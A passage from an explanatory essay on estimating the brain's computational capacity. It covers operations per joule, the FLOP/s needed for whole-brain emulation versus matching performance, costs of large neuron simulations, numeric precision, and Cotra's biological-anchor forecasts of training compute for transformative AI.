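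The answer is different for very small networks. Graph500's *November 2025 Green* (2025), a ranking by energy efficiency, lists a single Chinese node that reaches 1.8 × 10¹² TEPS on 83 watts. Ten of these would match the low end of the brain's range, and even at $100,000 each they would cost under $40 an hour over three years. But the node searched a network of about a billion links, roughly 200,000 times fewer than the brain has. On a network that small, the machine avoids most of the long-distance traffic that AI Impacts wanted to measure, so the node's score is poor evidence that the forecast came true.

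### Operations per joule

People often describe the brain as vastly more efficient than any computer. Its efficiency is its estimated operations per second divided by the power it uses. Researchers agree fairly well on the power but not on the number of operations.

Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, counted synaptic operations, multiplying 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses by an average of 0.7 spikes a second and dividing by 20 watts to get 3.5 × 10¹² to 3.5 × 10¹³ operations per joule. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) assumed 10¹⁸ operations a second on about 25 watts, or 4 × 10¹⁶ per joule. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives an estimate for the brain between those two, and estimates that systems built on NVIDIA's Blackwell and Rubin chips achieve 10¹² to 10¹³ FLOPs per joule when running AI models.

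The answer also depends on what counts as an operation in the computer. The most efficient supercomputer of November 2025 performed 73.28 billion FLOPs per joule on 64-bit numbers, according to insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025). The processor in LineShine, the leading machine of 2026, is only a little more efficient. *TOP500 at ISC’26* (Cozma, 2026) gives its speed as 60.3 × 10¹² FLOP/s on 690 watts, or 87 billion FLOPs per joule. AI systems do far more operations per joule, largely because they use much shorter numbers. The table compares the brain with the November 2025 supercomputer and with an AI system at the top of the estimated range.

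| Estimate for the brain | Operations per joule | Against the supercomputer (64-bit) | Against an AI system at 10¹³ per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olin-Ammentorp, low | 3.5 × 10¹² | brain 48 times better | AI system 3 times better |
| Olin-Ammentorp, high | 3.5 × 10¹³ | brain 480 times better | brain 3.5 times better |
| *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, low | 5 × 10¹³ | brain 680 times better | brain 5 times better |
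| *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, high | 5 × 10¹⁵ | brain 68,000 times better | brain 500 times better |
| *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* | 4 × 10¹⁶ | brain 550,000 times better | brain 4,000 times better |

The same AI system is three times as efficient as the brain in one row and 4,000 times less efficient in another. Almost all of that difference comes from the assumed number of operations. If efficiency is measured in traversed edges per joule instead, a 20-watt brain is 40 to 1,400 times as efficient as the best machine on the Green Graph500 list, based on AI Impacts' figures.

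An older comparison had the same problem. Discover's *You're a Dim Bulb* repeats a claim attributed to the Stanford bioengineer Kwabena Boahen that the brain performs 10¹⁶ synaptic events a second on 10 watts, and that an equally powerful computer would need a gigawatt. An AI system that performs 10¹³ FLOPs per joule would need one kilowatt to match that rate if each event counts as one FLOP, and a megawatt if each counts as a thousand, the figure Kurzweil used for detailed neurons.

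Comparing the energy that people and machines use for the same task avoids the need to count operations. Olin-Ammentorp made this comparison for language. People speak about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses 6 joules per word. Twelve language models running on NVIDIA processors used less energy per word. He counted all the energy the brain uses during speech because a person can't switch off the parts that speech doesn't need. But Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) reports that demanding mental tasks raise the brain's energy use by only about 5% over rest. That increase alone would be about 0.3 joules per word.

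The models' low figures also depend on serving many users at once. A processor fetches the model's parameters from memory and applies them to a whole batch of requests, so one transfer of data serves many users. With only one user, it has to repeat the transfer for every word. A brain can't share transfers this way because it handles one conversation at a time. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain's synapses hold 200 to 2,000 times as much information as the memory of the largest AI processor in his survey.

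## Floating-point operations: how much detail must be computed

The brain performs no floating-point operations. A neuron doesn't hold numbers as digits and exponents, and it has no circuit that multiplies them. A FLOP/s figure for the brain is therefore an estimate of how fast a computer would have to do arithmetic to reproduce some aspect of it. Carlsmith points out that such a figure doesn't require neurons and processors to work alike.

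In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), a summary of his study, Carlsmith compares the problem to building a bridge out of bricks when the only bridge nearby is steel. An engineer can work out how many bricks would do the steel's job, but only after specifying what the new bridge has to do, because the steel bridge has no fixed equivalent in bricks.

Some forecasters want a machine that copies the brain's internal workings, while others only want one that performs the same tasks equally well. Estimates for a copy run from 10¹⁵ to 10⁴³ FLOP/s, depending on how much detail the copy includes. For matching task performance alone, Carlsmith's main range is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

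### Copying the brain

Sandberg and Bostrom call a program a simulation if it reproduces a system's outward behaviour, and an emulation if it also reproduces the internal causes at some level of detail. Their 2008 study assumes that the brain has a level below which the details stop mattering. This is true of lasers, since physicists can predict how the light grows and decays without following each atom, but not of turbulent fluids, where small eddies keep changing the large ones. If the brain is like a turbulent fluid in this respect, whole brain emulation is infeasible.

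Nobody knows where the brain's cut-off lies, so Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing needed at each of several levels, adapted from a list by the neuroscientist John Fiala. They multiplied three numbers:

R = items to update × FLOPs per update × updates per second

| What the copy keeps track of | Items | FLOPs per update | Updates per second | Requirement (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
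| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹³ connections | 1 | 10² | 10¹⁵ |
| Spiking neurons | 10¹⁵ connections | 10 | 10³ | 10¹⁸ (the factors give 10¹⁹) |
| Electrical state of small sections of each neuron | 10¹⁵ sections | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²² |
| Small molecules used in metabolism | 10¹⁸ concentrations | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁵ |
| Proteins | 10¹⁹ | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁶ |
| States of protein complexes | 10²⁰ | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁷ |
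| Locations of protein complexes | 10²¹ | 10³ | 10⁶ | 10³⁰ |
| Individual molecules | 10²⁵ | 10³ | 10¹⁵ | 10⁴³ |

They gave no figures for the two coarsest levels, which deal with whole brain regions and abstract modules, or for quantum effects.

Time steps account for much of the range. Simulating individual molecules instead of the locations of protein complexes raises the requirement by thirteen orders of magnitude. Four of those come from having more items, and the other nine come from updating them every millionth of a billionth of a second, because molecules move that fast. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) write in their survey of the field, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, that molecular simulations typically cover a few trillionths or billionths of a second. They think it unrealistic to simulate even one neuron this way for a useful length of time.

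The printed figures also contain some slips. The factors for spiking neurons multiply to 10¹⁹, but the table gives 10¹⁸, which would match 10¹⁴ connections. For the electrical level, Sandberg and Bostrom assumed 1,000 FLOPs per millisecond for each section of a neuron, but multiplied this by 10,000 steps per second instead of 1,000 milliseconds per second. Read literally, their assumption gives 10²¹.

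In an appendix, Sandberg and Bostrom made a second estimate for the same level of detail. They multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 10⁴ sections each and 1,200 FLOPs per section, and got 1.2 × 10¹⁸. The 1,200 comes from a 2004 paper by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, which Zanichelli and colleagues cite for FLOP counts of that size per millisecond. If Sandberg and Bostrom treated it as a count per second, which seems likely, the correct answer is 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs per second. The study's two figures for much the same model differ by four orders of magnitude, and most of that gap looks like a confusion of milliseconds with seconds. At an 18-month doubling time, the full gap would move a forecast by about 20 years.

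The study grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford, where participants answered an informal poll on how much detail an emulation would need. Most chose a level between spiking neurons and metabolism, which corresponds to 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Two were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others thought the first emulations might have to track the states or locations of protein complexes, which would take far more computing than later emulations would need once researchers knew what to leave out.

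The required detail also depends on whether the emulation must keep a particular person's memories and skills or only behave like a typical human, a distinction Sandberg and Bostrom make. Fiala thought that reproducing individual character required simulating at least spiking neurons, while some other participants wanted to simulate at least the electrical level.

An emulated brain would also need a body and surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a convincing environment for all the senses would take several hundred trillion FLOP/s, which they called a minuscule fraction of the computing needed for the brain. That is true if the emulation models spiking neurons or anything finer, but if the brain needs only 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the environment might add a third or more to the total.

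### Matching what the brain does

Carlsmith asked how much computing would be enough to do any cognitive task a person can do. His examples include writing code to solve a complex software problem within an hour and reviewing a *Nature* submission within a week. The machine doesn't have to think the way a person does, so the program can leave out any detail that doesn't affect the result.

He gave the most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the computing needed to model the signals between cells. He assumed 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and 0.1 to 1 spikes a second per neuron, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes reaching synapses each second. He allowed 1 to 100 FLOPs for each spike that reaches a synapse. One FLOP is enough to add the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's total, and the higher figures allow for complications.

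(10¹³ to 10¹⁵) × (1 to 100) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

A model of the brain must also compute whether each neuron fires. Carlsmith allowed 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, which for 10¹¹ neurons again gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The top of that range is enough to run the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of equations from 1952 that describes the currents through a neuron's membrane. Carlsmith expected many computational neuroscientists to consider that much detail unnecessary.

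The sum leaves out learning and the brain's remaining signals, but Carlsmith argued that both could be computed within the same total. Much of learning happens more slowly than spiking, though he considered it a significant source of uncertainty. The remaining signals include chemicals that spread between cells, the activity of non-neuronal cells, and electric fields. Most of these are slower, rarer or less precise than spikes, so a program could update them less often.

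His other three methods served mainly as checks on this range.

| Method | Basis | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Signals between neurons | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional | Retina, using Moravec's instruction count | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Functional | Retina, using artificial neural networks | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Functional | Visual cortex, using image classifiers | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
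| Limit | Energy needed to erase bits | at most 10¹⁹ to 7 × 10²¹ |
| Communication | Comparison with one AI processor | 10¹⁴ or less |
| Communication | Traversed edges on supercomputers | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

Moravec's estimate of 10⁹ instructions a second for the retina covers only the detection of edges and movement. Newer neural networks that predict the firing of the retina's output cells seem to need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the whole retina. These networks capture more of what the retina does, but Carlsmith was very unsure how their computing needs would scale up to a million cells, and suspected that they use much more arithmetic than the task requires.

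For the visual cortex, Carlsmith started with the image classifier EfficientNet-B2, which uses about 10⁹ FLOPs per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so keeping up would take 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. In his middle case, he guessed that people use 1% of the visual cortex for this task, and that a program would need 100 times as much computing to match them. The visual cortex has 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, so the task would occupy 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain.

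10¹⁰ × 100 ÷ (0.0001 to 0.001) = 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

He described the two guesses as "very made-up", and varying them produces the wider range in the table. The calculation is still useful as a test of very high requirements, because getting well above 10¹⁷ means assuming either that classifying pictures takes up a tiny part of the visual cortex or that existing classifiers are more than 1,000 times worse than people.

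The communication estimates depend on how engineers build computers. AI Impacts found that eight leading supercomputers performed 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each edge they traversed per second. Multiplying the brain's traversed edges per second by about 500 gives the 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ in the table. If engineers added arithmetic circuits to those machines without improving their networks, the estimate for the brain would rise even though the brain had not changed. The lower figure comes from Paul Christiano, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, who thought the brain's communication looked no better than that of a single V100, an NVIDIA processor that cost about $10,000.

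Carlsmith judges that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, mainly on the basis of the mechanistic method. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* quotes a similar conclusion, that machines with about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s exceed the brain's basic functional capacity. That conclusion comes from comparing narrow AI programs with the parts of the brain that do the same work.

This estimate may be too low. Carlsmith acknowledged that the experts he spoke to were probably more sympathetic than average to low estimates. They also disagreed about where to put the burden of proof. Some would add detail to simple models that had worked only if shown it was necessary, while others would leave out detail of the cell only if shown it was safe. Neuroscientists can't yet settle by experiment how much detail is needed, because they have no way to record all of a living neuron's inputs along with its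 output. They have had a wiring diagram of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but still can't simulate the animal's full range of behaviour.

### Why the two aims give such different numbers

Part of the difference comes from how often synapses are updated, not from biological detail. For spiking neurons, Sandberg and Bostrom assumed 10¹⁵ connections, each updated 1,000 times a second at 10 FLOPs per update, which makes 10¹⁹ FLOPs per second. If each connection is updated only when a spike arrives, about once a second, the total is 10¹⁶. The first method takes a thousand times more computation because it updates every synapse each millisecond, even though almost none of them has just received a spike. That gap amounts to 15 years of growth in computing power with an 18-month doubling time.

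The rest of the difference comes from choosing which details of the brain to leave out. Moving from Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to the estimate of 10²² for simulating the brain's electrical activity adds seven orders of magnitude, or 35 years at the same rate. Simulating metabolism as well adds ten in total, or 50 years.

But the lower figures require more knowledge. Sandberg and Bostrom argued that if an emulation's builders had a complete scan of a brain and the local rules that govern each part, the emulation would think even if they didn't understand how. The coarser the model, the more its builders have to understand about what each part does. A programmer who aims at performance alone has to invent the working program, or train one. The extra computing in an emulation substitutes for understanding the brain, so a forecaster can't choose 10¹⁵ just because computers reach it sooner.

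Kurzweil gave separate estimates for doing what each brain region does (10¹⁶ calculations a second) and for copying it in detail (10¹⁹). Others have merged the two. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) reports both figures but concludes that, by his calculations, the hardware to simulate the brain already exists. Supercomputers had passed 10¹⁶ by then, but LineShine, the fastest machine in the November 2026 ranking, reaches only about a fifth of 10¹⁹. Yet xAI's Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 NVIDIA H100 processors, was theoretically capable of more than 10²⁰ FLOP/s in 2024, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The figures for the two machines are so far apart because they count different kinds of floating-point operations.

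### A FLOP can be long or short

A computer stores each floating-point number in a fixed number of bits, and one multiplication counts as one FLOP however many bits the numbers have. The TOP500 ranking uses 64-bit numbers, which are accurate to about sixteen decimal digits. The figure for Colossus is for 16-bit numbers, which are accurate to three or four. AI companies now run many models on 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, and a 4-bit number can take only sixteen different values.

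Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less data traffic, so a chip can do many more operations with them. NVIDIA rates its Rubin processor at 50 petaflops (5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s) on 4-bit numbers, about 17.5 petaflops on 8-bit numbers, and about 33 teraflops (3.3 × 10¹³) with its 64-bit circuits. The 4-bit rate is about 1,500 times the 64-bit rate, partly because NVIDIA gives most of the chip to short numbers, which its AI customers want.

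Here is how many Rubin processors it would take to meet three of the requirements above, if speed were all that mattered:

| Requirement (FLOP/s) | 4-bit | 8-bit | 64-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵, Carlsmith's judgement for performance | 0.02 | 0.06 | 30 |
| 10¹⁸, spiking neurons | 20 | 57 | 30,000 |
| 10²², electrical state of each neuron | 200,000 | 570,000 | 300 million |

One processor equals fifty brains by the 4-bit count and a thirtieth of a brain by the 64-bit count. With an 18-month doubling time, switching between the two counts moves a forecast by nearly 16 years, more than the choice between a $1,000 and a $1 million computer usually moves it.

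Precision can also distort the growth rate. Carlsmith put the V100, released in 2017, at up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is a figure for 16-bit arithmetic. Rubin's 4-bit speed is 500 times higher, a tenfold gain every 3.3 years. In 64-bit arithmetic, the V100 reached about 7.8 teraflops and Rubin is only about four times as fast, so a tenfold gain would take 14 years. A chart of each chip's best advertised speed combines the gains from faster hardware with the gains from shorter numbers, and developers can't shorten a 4-bit number much further.

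Most estimates for the brain don't specify the kind of FLOP. Carlsmith's limit method shows how much this can matter. If each FLOP erases one bit, the Landauer bound of 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second is also the limit in FLOP/s. That limit falls to about 10²¹ for 8-bit numbers, and to about 10¹⁹ if each operation erases as many bits as a present-day multiplier circuit does.

Short numbers may be good enough for the strength of a synapse, which by most estimates holds no more than about five bits. They work less well for a neuron's voltage. A detailed simulation changes the voltage by a tiny amount every tenth of a millisecond, and a 4-bit number has only sixteen possible values, so most of those changes would round to zero. If the goal is to match the brain's performance, the success of AI models on short numbers suggests that 8-bit or even 4-bit speeds are often a fair comparison. Using 16 or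 32 bits is safer for emulating the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues assume 16-bit arithmetic when estimating speed and 32-bit storage when estimating memory.

### What large simulations have cost

Researchers have already run networks with as many neurons as a human brain, though the neurons were simple and the wiring was mostly guessed. The computation these runs used is a check on theoretical estimates of how much is needed.

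To turn a run into a requirement, one multiplies the machine's speed by how many times slower than real time it ran. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) lists several early examples. One used Japan's K computer to simulate 1.86 billion neurons and 11.1 trillion synapses, and took 2,482 seconds for each second of brain time. Zanichelli and colleagues put the machine's speed at 11.3 petaflops, so one simulated second used up

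2,482 × (11.3 × 10¹⁵) = 2.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs of capacity

That is 2.5 million FLOPs per synapse, or 250 times the figure for spiking neurons based on Sandberg and Bostrom's factors. At that rate, a whole brain with 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses would require 2.5 × 10²⁰ to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Most of the capacity was probably idle while the processors waited for data.

Yamazaki and colleagues later simulated the cerebellum on the same computer, with 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses. The simulation ran 578 times slower than real time. The team tested it on a reflex that moves the eyes to follow a scene, and the main output cells fired at rates within the range that biologists see in animals.

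Lu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai then simulated all 86 billion neurons, with 47.8 trillion synapses, on 14,012 graphics processors. The program ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on whether the neurons fired at an average of 7, 15 or 30 Hz. Even with perfect scaling, running it in real time would take 0.9 to 1.7 million of those processors. If the slowest run was the one at 30 Hz, four times as many spikes less than doubled the running time, so much of the computation didn't depend on whether neurons fired. A forecaster who counted only spikes would have missed that computation.

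The Fudan model was also much simpler than a brain. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, notes that it averaged about 600 synapses per neuron, five to ten times fewer than in a real brain. The researchers had no map of individual connections, so they inferred the wiring from a scan of one researcher's brain at a resolution a million times coarser than a cell.

In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) describe the largest run so far, which simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of the LineShine supercomputer. The simulated neurons add up their inputs and fire at a threshold, and the synapses never change, so the model can't learn. The program sustained 24.44 petaflops, about 1.1% of the nodes' combined peak of about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on 64-bit numbers.

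That is nearly the same speed as LineShine's 22 petaflops on the Conjugate Gradient benchmark, and for similar reasons. Delivering a spike takes little arithmetic, but the program has to find the right synapses in memory and send many small messages between nodes. Feng and colleagues found that the average message was 357 bytes, while the network needs packets of several thousand bytes to approach full speed. They sped up the program by bundling messages and by using the natural delay before a spike arrives to send it early.

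The 24 petaflops is the speed at which the machine worked, not the speed needed to match the brain. A simulation that ran a hundred times slower than real time would need a machine a hundred times as fast to run in real time.

Memory set the minimum size of the machine. The whole-brain model needed at least 4,608 nodes, which together hold about 2.7 petabytes. According to Carlsmith, Izhikevich had years earlier lacked the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store his synapses, so his program recomputed the connections at every time step. Feng and colleagues developed a version of this method that recreates a neuron's synapses only when it fires. In a test on 144 nodes, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of the original. The method saves memory by doing more arithmetic, for which LineShine has spare capacity. But it only works if the synapses follow a statistical rule and stay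 fixed, so a copy of a particular person's brain would have to store each synapse.

Simulating neurons in more detail takes far more computation. Feng and colleagues cite a simulation of a mouse's cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which modelled the electrical behaviour of each neuron in detail. It sustained an estimated 7.31 petaflops on 145,728 nodes, but had only 9 million neurons, nearly 10,000 times fewer than the model on LineShine.

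### Recent estimates for emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues based their estimates on the arithmetic in each neuron model. The simplest kind of spiking neuron takes 4 to 40 FLOPs per millisecond, and a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand. For 86 billion neurons, the simplest kind comes to 3 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and a Hodgkin-Huxley model at 1,200 FLOPs per millisecond comes to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

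The survey's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), estimates that a human-scale simulation would need about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. A mouse brain would need 5 to 10 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes. The human total is much higher than the figures for neurons because synapses account for most of the computation. Simulations typically update everything every 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 times a second. At 10 FLOPs per update, 10¹⁴ synapses alone require 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

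Updating a synapse only when a spike arrives would cut the total by a couple of orders of magnitude or more, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. That would bring it to around 10¹⁷, the top of Carlsmith's range for performance. Few programs for graphics processors support this method yet. The method also helps less when many neurons fire at once, and it doesn't suit the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, whose variables change continuously between spikes.

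Schons, who co-wrote the survey, estimates that the simplest human-scale simulation would need 20,000 graphics processors, compared with 20 for a mouse. Either speed or memory could explain the figure for a human.

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, so 10¹⁹ FLOP/s takes 10,000 of them. Each has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing 1 to 3 petabytes takes 12,500 to 37,500. The two counts differ much more with newer chips. At their 4-bit speed, 200 Rubin processors would provide 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, but they would hold less than 6% of the smallest memory estimate. Storing the model would take about 3,500 to 10,400 of them.

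Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak arithmetic speed has grown threefold every two years, while the speed of reading memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. At those rates, a tenfold gain takes about 4 years for arithmetic, 10 for memory and 14 for the links. A forecaster who states the requirement in FLOP/s will naturally use the arithmetic rate, but large brain simulations spend most of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

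## Computation for learning instead of running

A machine fast enough to match the brain still needs a program, and developers now produce the most capable AI programs by training neural networks. Training a large model takes far more computation than running it for a day. A figure in FLOP/s leaves out training because it measures only runtime compute, the rate of computation needed to run a trained system. To include training, a forecaster has to use a total (FLOP) instead of a rate (FLOP/s).

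*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) switched from the computation needed to run a system to training compute, the total computation used to produce the trained system. Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, which also funded Carlsmith's study. She asked when a developer would be able to afford the training compute for transformative AI (TAI), meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody had trained such a system, so she guessed the total in six ways, each based on a biological quantity that she called an anchor. All six assume the algorithms of 2020, and she allowed for later improvements separately.

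Cotra also asked how much computation the richest developer could buy for a single training run, whereas Kurzweil and Moravec had mostly asked what a $1,000 computer could do.

### The lifetime anchor

The smallest estimate treats a person's upbringing as the training run. Cotra used Carlsmith's central figure for the brain's computation per second and assumed that an intelligent person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity.

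10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

That much computing would have cost $10 million at 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, an optimistic price for 2020. DeepMind had used only about a tenth as much computing to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft.

Cotra doubted that developers could train a machine as efficiently as a child learns, so she raised the median by three orders of magnitude, to 10²⁷. She called the size of this increase somewhat arbitrary but gave several reasons for it. AlphaStar had played StarCraft for the equivalent of 10,000 human lifetimes, and the language model GPT-3 had read about 100 lifetimes' worth of text. Babies may also be born with some grasp of faces, language and physical objects, which a machine would have to learn. A brief comparison by Christiano had found that human inventions tend to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times more to make than their natural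 counterparts.

Her second adjustment was based on economics: if 10²⁴ FLOP were enough to train a transformative model, some company would probably have done it already, or at least made a great deal of money from a lesser model. She therefore ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP, the total used to train AlphaStar, and reduced the probability of anything up to 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution and raised its median to about 10²⁸.

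The final figure is 10,000 times the biological quantity it started from. That factor does not come from a measurement of the brain, and at the growth rates she assumed, it delays the date for this anchor by about ten years.

### The neural-network anchors

Cotra gave the most weight to three anchors that start from the brain's speed instead of its lifetime total. They assume that a transformative model needs about as much computing per second as a brain, and that developers train it in roughly the way they trained the models of 2020. The total is a product of three numbers:

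training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per example × number of examples

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. For a language model, that amount of data is three or four words, however fast the computer runs.

For the first number, Cotra used 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her figure for the brain, because she thought the neural networks of 2020 were less efficient than brains.

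The number of examples depends on the number of parameters. She expected each parameter to take part in 1 to 100 FLOPs per input, and the model to process 0.1 to 10 inputs per second. That gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOPs per parameter per second, so a model that runs at 10¹⁶ FLOPs per second would have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. Her median was 3 × 10¹⁴, which is within the usual range for the number of synapses in a brain.

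Larger models need more examples, and from earlier training runs she estimated that the number of examples grows as the number of parameters raised to the power 0.8. In a worked example she multiplied this by a constant of 1,700. For the transformative model, the same formula gives

1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples

or about two per parameter.

The remaining number, the subjective seconds per example, is what Cotra called the effective horizon length. It is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once. A model that learns to run a company might have to wait years. She considered everything from one second to several years plausible and named this as her biggest source of uncertainty, so she divided the range into three parts:

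- The short-horizon anchor covers 1 second to 17 minutes, with a median of 32 seconds.
- The medium-horizon anchor covers 17 minutes to 12 days, with a median of 8.8 hours.
- The long-horizon anchor covers 12 days to 32 years, with a median of about one year.

For the medium horizon, 10¹⁶ × 32,000 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ is about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP. Her medians, which come from a simulation that draws each quantity from a range, are somewhat lower: about 10³¹ for the short horizon, 3 × 10³⁴ for the medium and 10³⁸ for the long. Epoch AI's 2022 summary of her report gave 10³² for the short horizon and 10³⁷ for the long. The difference is probably only rounding. The three horizons are a thousandfold apart, so a medium figure of 3 × 10³⁴ implies 3 × 10³¹ for the short and 3 × 10³⁷ for the long, and each is about halfway between the two published values on a logarithmic scale.

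The case for a long horizon starts with Cotra's view that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. She thought researchers were unlikely to write such a learning method by hand, so they would have to train a model to learn well, much as evolution selected animals that learned well. That selection happened once per generation, so each training example might have to last months or years.

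She also listed ways around this. People can reward an action that they expect to pay off later, as parents do when they praise a child for doing homework. A model can learn short steps of reasoning and string them together. Long-term skills might also be simple enough to learn from few examples. OpenAI's program for the game Dota played well after training with a horizon of about two minutes, although a match lasts about twenty.

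A simple model in her report shows how much the requirement depends on such guesses. Suppose a fifth of the training data goes to skills that take one second, a fifth of the rest to skills that take ten seconds, and so on up to a billion seconds. The average horizon is then 4.4 years. If the share at each step is four fifths instead, the average falls to 15 minutes. Nobody has measured this share, and raising it from one fifth to four fifths lowers the requirement by five orders of magnitude.

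The switch to training compute also magnifies disagreements about the brain's speed. A model that performs ten times as many operations per second has ten times as many parameters and needs about six times as many training examples, so training it takes more than sixty times as much compute. Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain spans four orders of magnitude, which grows to about seven for training compute. The lifetime anchor keeps the range at four because it multiplies the brain's speed by a fixed number of seconds.

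### The genome and evolution anchors

The genome anchor keeps the model's speed of 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second but cuts the number of parameters to 7.5 × 10⁸, the number of bytes in the human genome. Evolution did not search through every possible arrangement of synapses. It searched through much shorter genomes, each of which contains instructions for growing a brain. Cotra paired this with horizons of 1 to 32 years, or about 1.7 × 10⁸ seconds in the middle of the range. With one example per parameter, the total is

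10¹⁶ × (1.7 × 10⁸) × (7.5 × 10⁸) ≈ 10³³ FLOP

Her simulation gives a median of about 3 × 10³³. This is lower than the medium-horizon figure despite the much longer horizon, because the model has 400,000 times fewer parameters.

She doubted that researchers could soon design anything so compact, because each parameter would have to take part in millions of operations per step, compared with 1 to 100 in ordinary networks. She also tested the idea on the smaller problem of training a model a tenth the size of a mouse's brain to learn an unfamiliar video game within an hour. Training an ordinary network to do this would take about $200 million of computing, so it was unsurprising that nobody had. A network with only as many parameters as a mouse's genome has bytes would cost less than $3 million to train, and at that price researchers who had tried to train models of this kind should have had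 more success.

The evolution anchor adds up the computation in every animal brain since neurons first appeared. Cotra assumed that this period lasted about 10¹⁶ seconds, with an average population of 10²¹ animals. She assumed each animal had about as much computing power as a nematode (a tiny worm), which she estimated at 10⁴ FLOP/s.

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Nematodes account for most of the total because there are so many of them. By the same method, all humans alive in 2020 performed about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, slightly less than the nematodes.

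Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collected other estimates of this anchor that allow for simulating the environment as well as the brains. One estimate, for simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule, is 10⁶⁰ FLOP. Another converts the sunlight that reaches the Earth into computation at the Landauer limit, which gives 10⁴⁵ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt preferred to convert the sunlight at the efficiency of a living body, which gave 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. Counting every animal's brain already includes much computation that had nothing to do with human intelligence, and Cotra pointed out that natural populations are probably much larger than a designed search would need. She treated the evolution anchor as close to an upper limit.

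### From six anchors to one date

Cotra weighted the anchors by how likely she thought each was to describe the cheapest training run that would work.

| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
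| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | not stated | 10% |

Epoch AI swapped two of these weights in its summary, giving 15% to the short horizon and 20% to the long one.

The date also depends on how fast the affordable amount of training grows. Cotra assumed three trends from 2025 onwards:

- Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, up to a maximum saving of two to five orders of magnitude.
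- The price of computing would halve every 2.5 years and eventually level off.
- Spending on the largest training run would start at $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the richest country.

Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, so its growth combines the growth of both. For the medium-horizon anchor, where algorithms halve the computation required every two years, effective compute grows about 2.6-fold a year, and the time it takes to grow tenfold, D, is 2.4 years.

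If 10¹⁷ FLOP cost a dollar in 2020 and prices halved every 2.5 years, $1 billion would buy 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. Reaching the medium-horizon figure takes another 7.9 orders of magnitude:

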